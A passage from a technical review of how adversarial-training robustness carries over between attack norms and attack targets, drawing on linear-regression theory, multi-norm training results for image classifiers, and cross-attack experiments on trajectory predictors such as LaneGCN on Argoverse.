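Adversarial training does find these rules. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that when a linear model has more weights than training examples, and the examples are linearly independent, adversarial training with a small enough budget gives the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Suppose the training data consist of two paths, a car parked at 1 m and a car that starts at zero and moves 1 m per step. By their formula, the largest such budget is 0.5 m for L∞ training, which produces the rule based on the first and last waypoints, and about 1.5 m for L2 training, which produces least squares. The ordinary training loss doesn't favor either rule over the fragile one, because all three fit the clean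 data perfectly.

With a budget of 1 m, least squares has an error of 5.98 m under the L∞ attack, compared with 4.16 m for the specialist, a gap of 1.82 m. Under the L2 attack, the first-and-last rule has an error of 3.02 m, compared with 1.55 m for the specialist, a gap of 1.48 m. The first error is 44% higher than the specialist's and the second is 95% higher, so the increase in error from training on the wrong norm depends on which norm was used for training and which for the attack. The second comparison also shows that a bound carried over from one attack to another can be weak. Every perturbation within an L2 budget of 1 m is also within an L∞ budget of 1 m, so training on L∞ already covers the L2 attack, and the first-and-last rule's 4.16 m limit still holds. But the rule's actual error under the L2 attack is 3.02 m, and the specialist's is about half that.

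Both hardened rules still do well in every case compared with the fragile rule. Least squares removes 90% of the damage under the L∞ attack, while the specialist removes 93%. A defence can therefore do clearly worse than a specialist against an unseen attack and still be well worth having.

The example also suggests that limits on a car's dynamics may narrow the gap. To do 5.98 m of damage to the least-squares rule, an attacker has to shift the first nine waypoints back by 1 m and the other eleven forward by 1 m, which would require the car to jump an extra 2 m within a tenth of a second. The straight-line perturbation does 4.16 m of damage to every exact rule and is easy to drive, since it requires only about 1 m/s of extra speed. If the attacker could use only constant-speed changes, all exact rules would be equally vulnerable and there would be no gap. A defence could then help only by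 forecasting ordinary constant-speed traffic less accurately. The forecast may not even be wrong, as in the hidden left turn that Schumann and colleagues discussed, because a car that really drove the altered path would probably end up about where the rule predicts.

More general regression theory supports the idea that the attacker's norm shapes the best defence. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, studied noisy data with normally distributed inputs and an attack limited by any norm. They found that, up to a constant factor, the most robust weights are those that minimise

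$$\lVert w-w_0\rVert_{\Sigma}^{2} + \varepsilon^{2}\,\lVert w\rVert_{*}^{2},$$

where *w*₀ is the true rule and the first term is the extra clean error from departing from it. For an L2 attack this is ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all the weights smoothly. Other norms give other solutions.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, let the attacker divide a total budget among the training examples instead of giving each the same amount. The same dual norm appears in their formula, and small budgets again lead to the exact fit with the smallest norm. When budgets are small, the rule that training selects therefore depends on the norm but not on how the attacker divides the budget.

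The mismatch can also grow with the number of inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues bounded the extra error that an L∞ attack causes in a model fitted for L2 attacks, and their bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 4.5 for 20 waypoints. The least-squares rule's L1 norm is 3.9 times its L2 norm, fairly close to that factor.

### Lateral and longitudinal targets

The same calculation shows what may happen when the attacker changes targets. Suppose one linear rule forecasts the car's lateral position from its past lateral positions, and another does the same for its longitudinal position. Both start as the fragile rule based on the last two waypoints, and the attacker can move each coordinate by up to 1 m.

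If the lateral and longitudinal rules have separate weights, L∞ training against lateral attacks reduces the lateral damage from 61 m to 4.16 m. The longitudinal damage remains at 61 m because the lateral error doesn't depend on the longitudinal weights, so training never adjusts them. If both directions use the same weights, hardening against attacks in one direction carries over completely to the other.

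Real networks probably lie somewhere in between, with early layers that serve both directions and later ones that are more specialised. To imitate this, suppose that each rule adds 30 times an estimated speed to the last waypoint, and that this speed is the average of a shared estimate and one specific to its direction. Lateral training changes the shared and lateral estimates equally because they affect the lateral forecast equally. Once both use the first and last waypoints, the lateral damage is down to 4.16 m. The longitudinal damage falls only to about 32.6 m, because the longitudinal estimate still uses the last two waypoints. Lateral training has removed 47% of the longitudinal damage, while direct longitudinal training would have removed 93%.

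This partial transfer is not guaranteed. The lateral forecast depends only on the average of the two estimates, so a training procedure could instead improve the lateral estimate alone, or make the shared one worse and compensate through the lateral one. The loss under lateral attacks would be the same in all these cases. A developer who monitors only that loss can't tell how much protection the longitudinal forecast has gained.

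### A bound on the loss under unforeseen attacks

For models that are not linear, Dai and colleagues looked for something a developer could measure during training that would limit the loss under an unforeseen attack. They divide a model into a feature extractor *h* and a final part that turns features into an output. The variation of *h* over a permitted set *N* is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an input, averaged over inputs:

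$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

Let *S* be the set used in training and *T* a larger set that contains it. Write *L* with a subscript for the expected worst-case loss over a set. Then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where σ limits how fast the final part can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The reasoning is short. The worst input in *T* and the worst input in *S* both belong to *T*, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the definition of *V*. The output can differ by at most σ times that distance, and the loss by at most ρσ times it.

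A developer who doesn't know *T* can't compute *V*(*h*, *T*). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an "expansion function", a fixed increasing function that converts variation over *S* into an upper limit on variation over *T*. If such a function exists, lowering the variation over *S* also lowers the limit for *T*. They proved that a linear expansion function exists for linear feature extractors when *S* is a norm ball, *T* adds a second norm ball, and the extractor's sensitivity differs between directions by no more than a fixed limit. If *S* contains only the clean input, no expansion function exists in general, because variation over a single point is always zero.

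The lateral example shows a similar failure. If *S* allows only lateral shifts and the two directions have separate weights, variation over *S* doesn't limit the longitudinal weights. With a cap on the ratio of longitudinal to lateral sensitivity, limiting lateral sensitivity would also limit longitudinal sensitivity, but ordinary training doesn't impose such a cap.

The bound suggests a new training objective, which Dai and colleagues call variation regularisation:

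$$\min_f \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big].$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the largest feature change the attacker can cause within *S*. In practice, PGD searches for the two most distant points at once.

They tested this on image classifiers. In each test on an unseen attack, the attacker could use either the training attack or another one, so the perturbations allowed in testing always included those used in training. A ResNet-18 network trained on L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 classified only 0.76% of images correctly when the attacker could also warp the image slightly. With the penalty, this rose to 34.40%. Accuracy against all the tested attacks together rose from 0.33% to 11.77%, while accuracy under the training attack hardly changed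 and clean accuracy fell from 88.49% to 85.21%. When the same network was trained on L∞ attacks, the penalty raised accuracy against all the attacks from 2.48% to 12.59%, but clean accuracy fell further, from 82.83% to 72.91%. Accuracy against the larger L2 attack also fell slightly, from 24.94% to 24.38%. The penalty clearly helps against some unseen attacks, but both networks are hardly robust, since they still misclassify about seven out of eight images when the attacker can use any of the tested attacks.

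To check whether expansion functions exist for real networks, the team measured variation in 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 from 15 training runs. In all four combinations of L∞ and L2 sets they tried, a straight line with a fairly small slope covered the points. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one architecture and two related norms, and the team says it remains unclear whether neural networks in general have such functions.

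They also acknowledge that the bound can be loose, as it is for the linear forecaster. For the least-squares rule, with an L2 budget of 1 m in training and an L∞ budget of 1 m in the test, the error actually increases by 5.98 − 1.55 = 4.43 m. The bound allows an increase of 11.96 m, because two permitted inputs can push the forecast in opposite directions, making the variation over the L∞ set twice 5.98 m.

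*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer bound that doesn't require one set to contain the other, so it applies to pairs such as sparse and dense attacks. It limits the difference in loss between any two attacks to the sum of how far each can move the model's output from its clean value, plus a term for the finite number of samples. Without the sampling term, it allows an increase of 5.98 + 1.55 = 7.53 m in the linear example. The proof assumes that the loss has an upper limit, which displacement error lacks unless the developer caps it.

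Both bounds compare one model's losses under two attacks, while the cross-attack gap compares two models under the same attack. Least squares has the lowest variation over the L2 set of any exact rule, so the penalty can't reduce that variation further without sacrificing accuracy on constant-speed traffic. Yet least squares does worse under the L∞ attack than the first-and-last rule, whose L2 variation is almost twice as high. A model that gives the same forecast for every input has no variation but is useless for prediction.

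### Nonlinear regression and deep predictors

Theory for nonlinear regression has made progress since 2025, but most of it concerns how fast errors can shrink as data accumulate. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, derived the best worst-case error that any method can guarantee when all it knows about the true function is how smooth it is. With *n* training examples, *d* inputs, smoothness β and an attack of radius *r*, the squared error is of the order of

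$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

The first term comes from the attack, and more data can't reduce it. The second is the usual error from learning from limited data. As in trajectory benchmarks, error is how far the forecast from the altered input falls from the true value for the original input.

The formula is the same for every norm from L1 to L∞ because it omits constant factors. With 20 inputs, the norms differ by factors of at most 20, so the omitted constants can hide the whole cross-attack gap, and the formula doesn't contradict the linear example. Results of this kind therefore can't settle how well robustness transfers between norms. They are also of little use for realistic amounts of data. Two coordinates at 20 waypoints make 40 inputs, and for β = 1 the second term is then *n* to the power −1/21. Even with all 324,557 Argoverse sequences, that term is about 0.55,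 compared with 1 for a single sequence. Predictors learn much faster than this, presumably because traffic is far more regular than an arbitrary smooth function.

In a follow-up, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) show that models that fit their training data exactly can match the best possible rate on clean inputs but not under attack. An exact fit reproduces any noise in the recorded values, so an attacker can move a new input onto the nearby training point with the largest noise. More data can make this worse, because it puts more training points within the attacker's reach. Adversarial training with a small budget also produces exact fits, as Ribeiro and colleagues showed, but these do no harm in the linear example because its constant-speed paths contain no noise. Real recordings contain tracking errors and unpredictable driving,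 so a small training budget might leave a weakness that a larger one would remove.

For a deep predictor, the linear calculation is at best a local approximation. The forecast responds almost linearly to a small enough perturbation, and its slopes with respect to the inputs take the place of the weights. Those slopes differ from scene to scene, so a predictor could depend on a few waypoints at a junction and on all of them on a motorway. With shifts of up to 1 m, the forecast may also switch from going straight on to turning, which a linear approximation can't capture. The regression results above are for a single output value, whereas a trajectory predictor produces dozens of coordinates and often several candidate futures.

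None of these results gives the size of the gap for a deep predictor on real traffic. The size depends on how much of the network the lateral and longitudinal forecasts share, how heavily the predictor relies on the map, and how much vehicle dynamics restrict the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem doesn't give it either, because nobody has shown that traffic data have the structure the theorem requires.

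## Experiments on image classifiers: transfer between norms and training on several attacks

Researchers measured the gap in robustness between seen and unseen attacks in image classifiers before Jiao and colleagues looked for it in trajectory predictors. Classifier studies report robust accuracy, the percentage of images a model still labels correctly under attack, so higher numbers are better.

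### Transfer from one attack to another

The cross-attack matrix that Kang and colleagues published in 2019 used full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Three of its five attack types limit pixel changes by the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. The other two are elastic warping and a JPEG attack, which makes limited changes to the numbers JPEG compression uses to represent an image. The team trained ResNet-50 networks, a common design, on each attack type at six or seven sizes and tested them against all 32 combinations of type and size.

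L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but higher accuracy against every other type. This held at every size where L∞ training helped, so it doesn't depend on how one matches the sizes of different attacks. Elastic training transferred poorly. At the larger sizes, it generally improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but reduced it against all four other types. Some of that loss may not be specific to attacks, since training on heavy distortions often makes a classifier less accurate on clean images too.

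Tramèr and Boneh, also in 2019, ran a smaller experiment with a starker result. They used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with budgets of 0.3 for L∞, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The last column below gives the union accuracy, the percentage of images that the model still classifies correctly under all three kinds of attack.

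| Trained on | L∞ attack | L1 attack | L2 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, averaged | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, worst only | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

L1 and L2 training protected fairly well against each other's attacks but not at all against L∞ attacks. L∞ training protected no better against L1 attacks than ordinary training did. On CIFAR-10, however, with smaller budgets, an L1-trained model kept 53.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks, not very far below the L∞-trained model's 71.0%. Under L1 attacks, the L∞-trained model kept only 16.4%, compared with 66.2% for the L1-trained model. Transfer of robustness between two norms therefore depends on the data and the budgets as well as on the norms.

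These experiments are seven years old, but the weakness they found persists. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that their worst accuracy across several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than their accuracy under L∞ attacks alone. The L∞-trained models were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* measured transfer across a wider range of attacks. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 model already trained against L∞ attacks, trained it for three more epochs (passes through the data) on one attack at a time, and recorded how its accuracy changed under each of the others. The changes added up to a net loss, probably in part because the starting model was already hardened and had robustness to lose, while an undefended model has almost none.

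Robustness transfers more easily when one perturbation set contains the other. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, let the attacker make changes up to ten times larger in the background of an image than in the foreground. This attack defeated conventionally hardened classifiers. Classifiers trained on the wider set resisted it better, and did about as well as the conventionally hardened ones against conventional attacks.

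### Gradient masking

Some of the MNIST accuracies would have been much higher with a weaker test. Under PGD with an L2 limit, the L∞-trained model kept 78.1% accuracy, more than the L2-trained model's 74.7%. Under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions and no gradients, the L∞-trained model fell to 14.0%, while the L2-trained model kept 81.7%. Tramèr and Boneh attribute this to gradient masking, meaning that harmful perturbations existed but PGD didn't find them by following the gradients.

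They found the cause in the network's first layer. Nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white, and L∞ training had produced filters that output zero until a pixel's value exceeds 0.3, which is exactly the L∞ limit on changes to each pixel. An L∞ attack therefore can't push a black pixel past that threshold, but an L1 or L2 attack can by concentrating its changes on a few pixels. However, the filter's output is constant below the threshold, so its gradient is zero and gives PGD no information about which pixels to brighten.

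The models trained on all three attacks developed the same filters. The filters reduced the training loss by making the L1 and L2 searches fail, which is partly why union accuracy stopped at about 50%. Without a trade-off between attacks, it could have reached 71.8%, the accuracy of the weakest of the three specialists.

A similar problem appeared on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a model on L1 attacks. It kept 69.1% accuracy under L1 PGD but only 7.9% once they added other L1 attacks. A model trained on all three norms kept 53.0% under the same L1 attacks. Because the L1-trained model is such a poor baseline, the cross-attack gap of minus 45 percentage points doesn't measure transfer.

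### Algorithms for training on several attacks

If transfer is unreliable, a developer can train on all the attacks that seem likely. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. For *K* attacks with permitted sets *S*₁ to *S*ₖ, one minimises the average of the worst-case losses and the other minimises the largest:

$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{\delta\in S_k}\mathcal{L}\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in S_k}\mathcal{L}\Big].$$

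Averaging and worst-case training both run every attack on every example. Averaging trains on all the resulting perturbations, while worst-case training keeps only the most damaging one. On CIFAR-10, worst-case training on L∞ and L1 attacks achieved a union accuracy of 61.1%, compared with the 66.2% that would be possible without a trade-off between the two. Both methods reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so the models could fit the attacks they were trained on, but they did worse on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised examples because they couldn't learn features robust to both attacks.

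Maini and colleagues objected that separate attacks each ignore what the others make possible. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single perturbation. At each step it tries one move per norm, returns each result to that norm's permitted set, and keeps whichever has the highest loss:

$$\delta_k = \Pi_{S_k}\big(\delta^{(m)} + v_k\big), \qquad \delta^{(m+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_k}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_k),\,y\big),$$

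where *v*ₖ is the steepest move under norm *k*. The search can therefore switch norms along the way.

In Maini and colleagues' tests, MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 42.1% for worst-case training and 34.9% for averaging. On CIFAR-10 it reached 47.0%, and averaging (40.6%) beat worst-case training (34.9%). MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, it exceeded 50% union accuracy with about 40% of the settings they tried, while worst-case training exceeded 40% with only 10% of its settings. These tests were harsher than Tramèr and Boneh's because they used more attacks and ten random restarts. The same MSD model scored 65.2% when Maini and colleagues imitated the earlier evaluation, so figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

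In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein (2022) trained all the methods from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the same network design and evaluation, and MSD no longer led. Worst-case training had a union accuracy of 44.0%, compared with 43.9% for MSD and 40.1% for averaging.

### Fine-tuning on the extreme norms

Croce and Hein wanted to make a model robust to several norms with no more computation than training against one. Their method, E-AT, leaves out L2 attacks and runs either an L1 or an L∞ attack on each batch, more often the one that currently causes more errors.

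The justification for leaving out L2 is geometric. A weighted average of a permitted L1 change and a permitted L∞ change shifts a linear classifier's score by the same weighted average of their separate effects, so it can't do more damage than the worse of the two. A linear classifier that resists both kinds of change therefore resists all their weighted averages, which form a set called the convex hull. With the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 for L∞ and 12 for L1, the hull contains every L2 change of size up to 0.62, which covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The two original sets alone cover L2 changes only up to 0.22.

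Neural networks aren't linear, so Croce and Hein tested the linear argument on them by varying the two budgets. They kept the L2 size covered by the hull constant while varying the L2 size covered by the original sets from 0.13 to 0.44. Resistance to L2 attacks hardly changed, as the argument predicts.

E-AT also works for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, on a model already robust to one norm. The table shows Croce and Hein's results after three epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, starting from an L∞-trained ResNet-18.

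| Fine-tuning method | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (L∞ training only) | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| One random norm per batch | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Average | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Worst case | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

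Averaging and worst-case training take about three times as long as training on one norm, and MSD about twice as long. E-AT adds almost no training time, and its union accuracy is within the run-to-run variation of the two best methods. All the methods lowered L∞ accuracy by three to five points. The drop was larger for the biggest network, whose L∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3% while its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised a ResNet-50's union accuracy from zero to 21.7% but lowered its clean accuracy from 62.9% to 58.0%.

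The time saved by using one attack per step grows with the number of attacks. The bandit study fine-tuned on 21 attacks, mostly visible distortions such as snow, blur and warping. Averaging over all of them took about 47,000 seconds, while drawing one at random per step took about 2,400. The two methods had almost identical average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 51.5% and 51.4%, up from 33.5% before fine-tuning. The study's own method also runs one attack per step, but favours attacks where training has recently lowered the model's losses, including its losses under other attacks. It reached 51.8%, too small an improvement over random choice to mean much, though it led by nearly two points on SVHN, a set of street-view house numbers.

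### Attacks outside the training set

Training on several norms can also help somewhat against attacks left out of training. Croce and Hein tested their CIFAR-10 models on eight attacks unseen in training: three that alter only some pixels, patches or the image's frame, and five that simulate fog, snow, Gabor noise, warping or JPEG artefacts. The best model trained on a single norm classified 8.6% of images correctly under all eight attacks, compared with 15.9% for the E-AT model. Their average accuracies over the eight attacks were 34.9% and 40.4%, respectively.

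The gain is real but uneven. Under the fog attack, an undefended model had an accuracy of 47.3%, while the models trained on several norms ranged from 33.5% to 37.2%. An attacker who can choose among the eight attacks still succeeds on about five images out of six.

Combining known attacks can also defeat a model that resists each of them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split the budget between two kinds of perturbation. For L∞ and L1 noise, this reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, in line with the convex-hull argument. For L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The hull argument doesn't cover rotations, because they move pixels instead of adding to their values.

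Provable robustness transfers just as poorly between norms. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained CIFAR-10 models so that a verification program could prove their robustness. The model trained for L∞ had provable L2 robustness on 6.0% of images, and the one trained for L2 had no provable L∞ robustness. Training for both norms increased the share of images with provable robustness in both, and also improved robustness to patches and geometric changes that were not part of training.

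### Results since 2024

In *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-ℓp Attacks*, Wang, Li and Hero (2024) retrain a copy of an L∞-trained network on L1 attacks for ten epochs, then look for a curve between the two sets of parameters along which every network resists both attacks. Averaging the outputs of five networks on this curve gave a union accuracy of 51.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.1% for E-AT and 38.4% for MSD. A single network from the curve reached only 41.9%, so nearly all of the advantage over E-AT comes from averaging, which requires running five networks on every image.

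*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) also takes networks from such a curve, but adds a component that decides how to use them for each input. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, is 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the method by Wang and colleagues and 15.2% for MSD. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, the figures are 39.7%, 37.5% and 35.8%. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best union accuracy at two settings on CIFAR-10. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses the low-compute method of drawing one norm for each batch. Progress is steady but slow, and on CIFAR-100 Robust CurveMoE still fails on more than four images out of five when the attacker can choose the norm.

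### What carries over to trajectories

The image results apply most directly when the attacker's perturbation set changes, for example from shifted waypoints to altered accelerations. They apply less directly when the attacker's target changes. L1 and L2 attackers alter an image differently, but both try to cause a wrong label. In Jiao and colleagues' study, three attackers under the same 1 m limit try to cause different errors. Jiao and colleagues cite Maini's paper, but they train a separate predictor for each target, so their study doesn't show what joint training would achieve.

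Worst-case training on ADE, lateral and longitudinal attacks together would probably amount to ADE training alone, because the ADE attack's path will always have the highest loss if the training loss ranks paths as ADE does and the search succeeds. Averaging avoids this, but if directional errors are averaged in metres, the longitudinal errors will dominate, since they were nearly twice as large as the lateral errors in the attacks by Zhang and colleagues. The bandit study had a similar problem with losses of very different sizes and compared their logarithms instead. Drawing one target per batch would take the least computation to try.

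The lack of class labels rules out some tools. Jiao and colleagues found that several popular image defences either can't be applied to trajectories or work poorly on them. Union accuracy must also be replaced, because a forecast isn't simply right or wrong. One could take the largest error across all attacks for each scene and average these over the scenes, or count the scenes in which every error stays below a threshold, such as the 2 m used for the miss rate. Because the errors are continuous, a compromise between attacks may add a few centimetres of error in many scenes, whereas a classifier would misclassify more images.

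Trajectories are also much smaller inputs than images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while an Argoverse path has 40. If each number can change by at most ε, the L2 norm of the whole change can reach ε times the square root of the count, which is about 55ε for the image and 6.3ε for the path. The L2 and per-number limits therefore differ by a smaller factor on paths, so the gaps in robustness between norms may well be smaller than on images.

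The convex-hull argument carries over to the linear forecaster, because a mixture of two perturbations shifts its forecast by the same mixture of their separate shifts. Suppose an attacker can change 20 waypoints in one coordinate, with a budget of 0.5 m for L∞ or 2 m for L1. The convex hull of the two sets of allowed changes contains every L2 change of up to 1 m. The least-squares rule has an error of 2.99 m under the L∞ attack and 1.23 m under the L1 attack, so its error under a 1 m L2 attack can't exceed 2.99 m. The actual error is 1.55 m. Changes to the curvature of a car's path are more like rotations of an image, since they bend the path instead of adding fixed shifts to it. A predictor trained on waypoint shifts and curvature changes separately could still be vulnerable to a mixture of the two.

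Gradient masking is less likely to arise in trajectory predictors the way it did on MNIST, because coordinates vary continuously and don't cluster at two values. It could still arise in other ways, but having so few inputs makes it easier to detect. If the gradient-free particle swarm used by Zhang and colleagues did much better than PGD on a hardened predictor, masking would be the likely reason.

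## Experiments on trajectory predictors: training on one attack target and testing on others

Jiao and colleagues appear to have published the only cross-attack matrix for trajectory predictors. They built it to test their own defence, SSAT. Their baseline, which they call Standard AT, is ordinary adversarial training on the final predicted trajectory, and its results show how much protection carries over when the attacker's target changes.

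### Design of the experiment

Jiao and colleagues trained three hardened versions of LaneGCN on Argoverse 1, one for each attack target. LaneGCN is a predictor that processes past paths and lanes separately and then combines them. The ADE attack pushes the forecast in whatever direction increases its error most, the lateral attack pushes it to the right, and the longitudinal attack pushes it forward. Each attack can move a past waypoint by up to 1 m. An earlier version of the paper, *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), reports the same matrix, with 10,000 scenes used for training and 2,000 attacked scenes for testing. The models overfitted after about 8,000 training scenes, whichever attack they trained on.

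The target determines which altered paths a model sees in training, but not what the model is penalised for. All three models minimise the same "smooth L1" loss between the forecast and the path the car really drove. For an error *e*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(e)=\begin{cases}0.5\,e^{2} & \text{if } |e|<1\\ |e|-0.5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the min–max formula for adversarial training, the attacker and the developer use the same loss. In these experiments, the attacker may try to increase only rightward error, but the model still learns to correct any forward or backward error the attack causes. This probably helps robustness carry over to other attack targets.

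A scene counts in training only if the error under attack exceeds a threshold. Jiao and colleagues don't report the threshold or how many scenes passed it, so the three models may have learned from different amounts of data.

### The matrix and its gaps

Each column below reports the error that its attack maximises. The figures in brackets are cross-attack gaps, the extra error compared with the model trained on that column's attack.

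| Trained on | ADE attack | Lateral attack | Longitudinal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 5.17 m | 1.58 m | 3.59 m |
| ADE attack | **3.76 m** | 0.83 m (+0.24) | 2.66 m (+1.02) |
| Lateral attack | 4.28 m (+0.52) | **0.59 m** | 3.01 m (+1.37) |
| Longitudinal attack | 3.33 m (−0.43) | 0.60 m (+0.01) | **1.64 m** |

The largest gap is 1.37 m, for the laterally trained model under the longitudinal attack. Longitudinal training protects against lateral attacks about as well as lateral training does, and it protects against the ADE attack better than training on that attack does. The longitudinally trained model is the best in two columns and within a centimetre of the best in the third, so this evidence favours longitudinal error for a developer who can train on only one of these targets.

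Lateral training still reduces the error under the longitudinal attack by 16% relative to the undefended model, compared with 54% for longitudinal training. The 16% is uncertain because Jiao and colleagues elsewhere give the undefended error as 3.33 m instead of 3.59 m, which would make the reduction only 10%.

These percentages compare total errors. Calculating the share of damage removed also requires each hardened model's clean error, but Jiao and colleagues report only the average for the three, an ADE of 1.67 m. They give the undefended model's clean ADE as 1.32 m in one table and 1.43 m in another. If all three hardened models were close to their average, ADE training removed about 45% of the ADE attack's damage, lateral training about 30% and longitudinal training about 55%.

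The paper's main comparison of defences also averages the three models' errors under attack. Standard AT's longitudinal error there is 2.44 m, an average of errors ranging from 1.64 m to 3.01 m. Jiao and colleagues also tested Standard AT on Argoverse 2 and Apolloscape but published only the three-model averages, so the paper doesn't show whether the same asymmetry appears on those datasets.

Whether the remaining errors are dangerous depends on the threshold used. Jiao and colleagues consider a lateral deviation of 0.3 m enough to enter the next lane on local roads in the US, and the smallest lateral error in the matrix is about twice that. Zhang and colleagues used half a lane width, 1.85 m, as the average deviation likely to affect a car's decisions. By that standard, all the lateral errors are tolerable, including the undefended model's.

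### Why longitudinal training might transfer better

The map may explain part of the asymmetry. Lane centrelines are a good guide to a car's future lateral position, and the attacker can't move them, but they are a much poorer guide to its speed. A model trained against lateral attacks could therefore become more robust by relying more on the map, which wouldn't help against longitudinal attacks. A model trained against longitudinal attacks would have to become less sensitive to small changes in the past waypoints, which could help against both kinds of attack.

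The averages for the other datasets offer some support. Standard AT reduced lateral error by about 60% on Argoverse 1 and 50% on Argoverse 2, but by only 25% on Apolloscape, which has no maps. However, it also reduced longitudinal error much less on Apolloscape (11%) than on Argoverse 1 (about a third). Adversarial training may work less well on Apolloscape for a reason other than the missing maps, such as the shorter inputs of six waypoints.

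Results from Zhang and colleagues count against the explanation. They tested the Trajectron++ predictor on nuScenes with and without a map. Under attack, adding the map barely changed the leftward error (2.10 m to 2.12 m) and reduced the rightward error from 2.68 m to 2.25 m. These models had no adversarial training, so their training did less to make them rely on the map, but the result doesn't suggest that a map gives much lateral protection by itself.

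The advantage of longitudinal training under the ADE attack is harder to explain. If adversarial training on ADE solved its min–max problem perfectly, no other model of the same design could have a lower worst-case ADE on the training data. The longitudinally trained model's 0.43 m lead must therefore come from an imperfection, such as a weak search for altered paths, too little training data, or the difference between ADE and the smooth L1 loss. A lack of data could particularly affect the ADE-trained model. The ADE attack may push one car left and another backward, so the model gets fewer examples of each kind of error than one trained against an attack that always pushes forward.

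### Differences in budget and search

The three attacks differ in more than their targets. Jiao, Liu and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material*, to the 2023 paper, list these settings for PGD, all with a step size of 0.01:

| Attack | Budget ε | Steps | Steps × step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 0.2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Lateral | 0.3 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Longitudinal | 0.3 | 20 | 0.2 |
| L1 and FDE (extra tests) | 0.4 | 20 | 0.2 |

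The paper doesn't explain how these budgets relate to the 1 m limit. The last column shows how far the usual form of PGD can move a coordinate from its starting value. If the search starts from the unaltered path, the longitudinal attack can use only 0.2 of its 0.3 budget, the same as the ADE attack, while the lateral attack can use its full 0.3. If the search starts from a random perturbation, the longitudinal attack can also reach 0.3.

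Every model in a column faces the same test attack, so the differences in attack settings affect the gaps mainly through training. They can't easily explain the 1.37 m gap, because the laterally trained model had the same nominal budget as the longitudinally trained one and twice as many steps, so if anything it trained on a more thorough attack. The ADE-trained model had a smaller nominal budget, which could explain some of its 1.02 m gap under the longitudinal attack and some of the longitudinally trained model's lead under the ADE attack. But a larger budget does not guarantee good protection against ADE attacks, since the laterally trained model had one and did worst.

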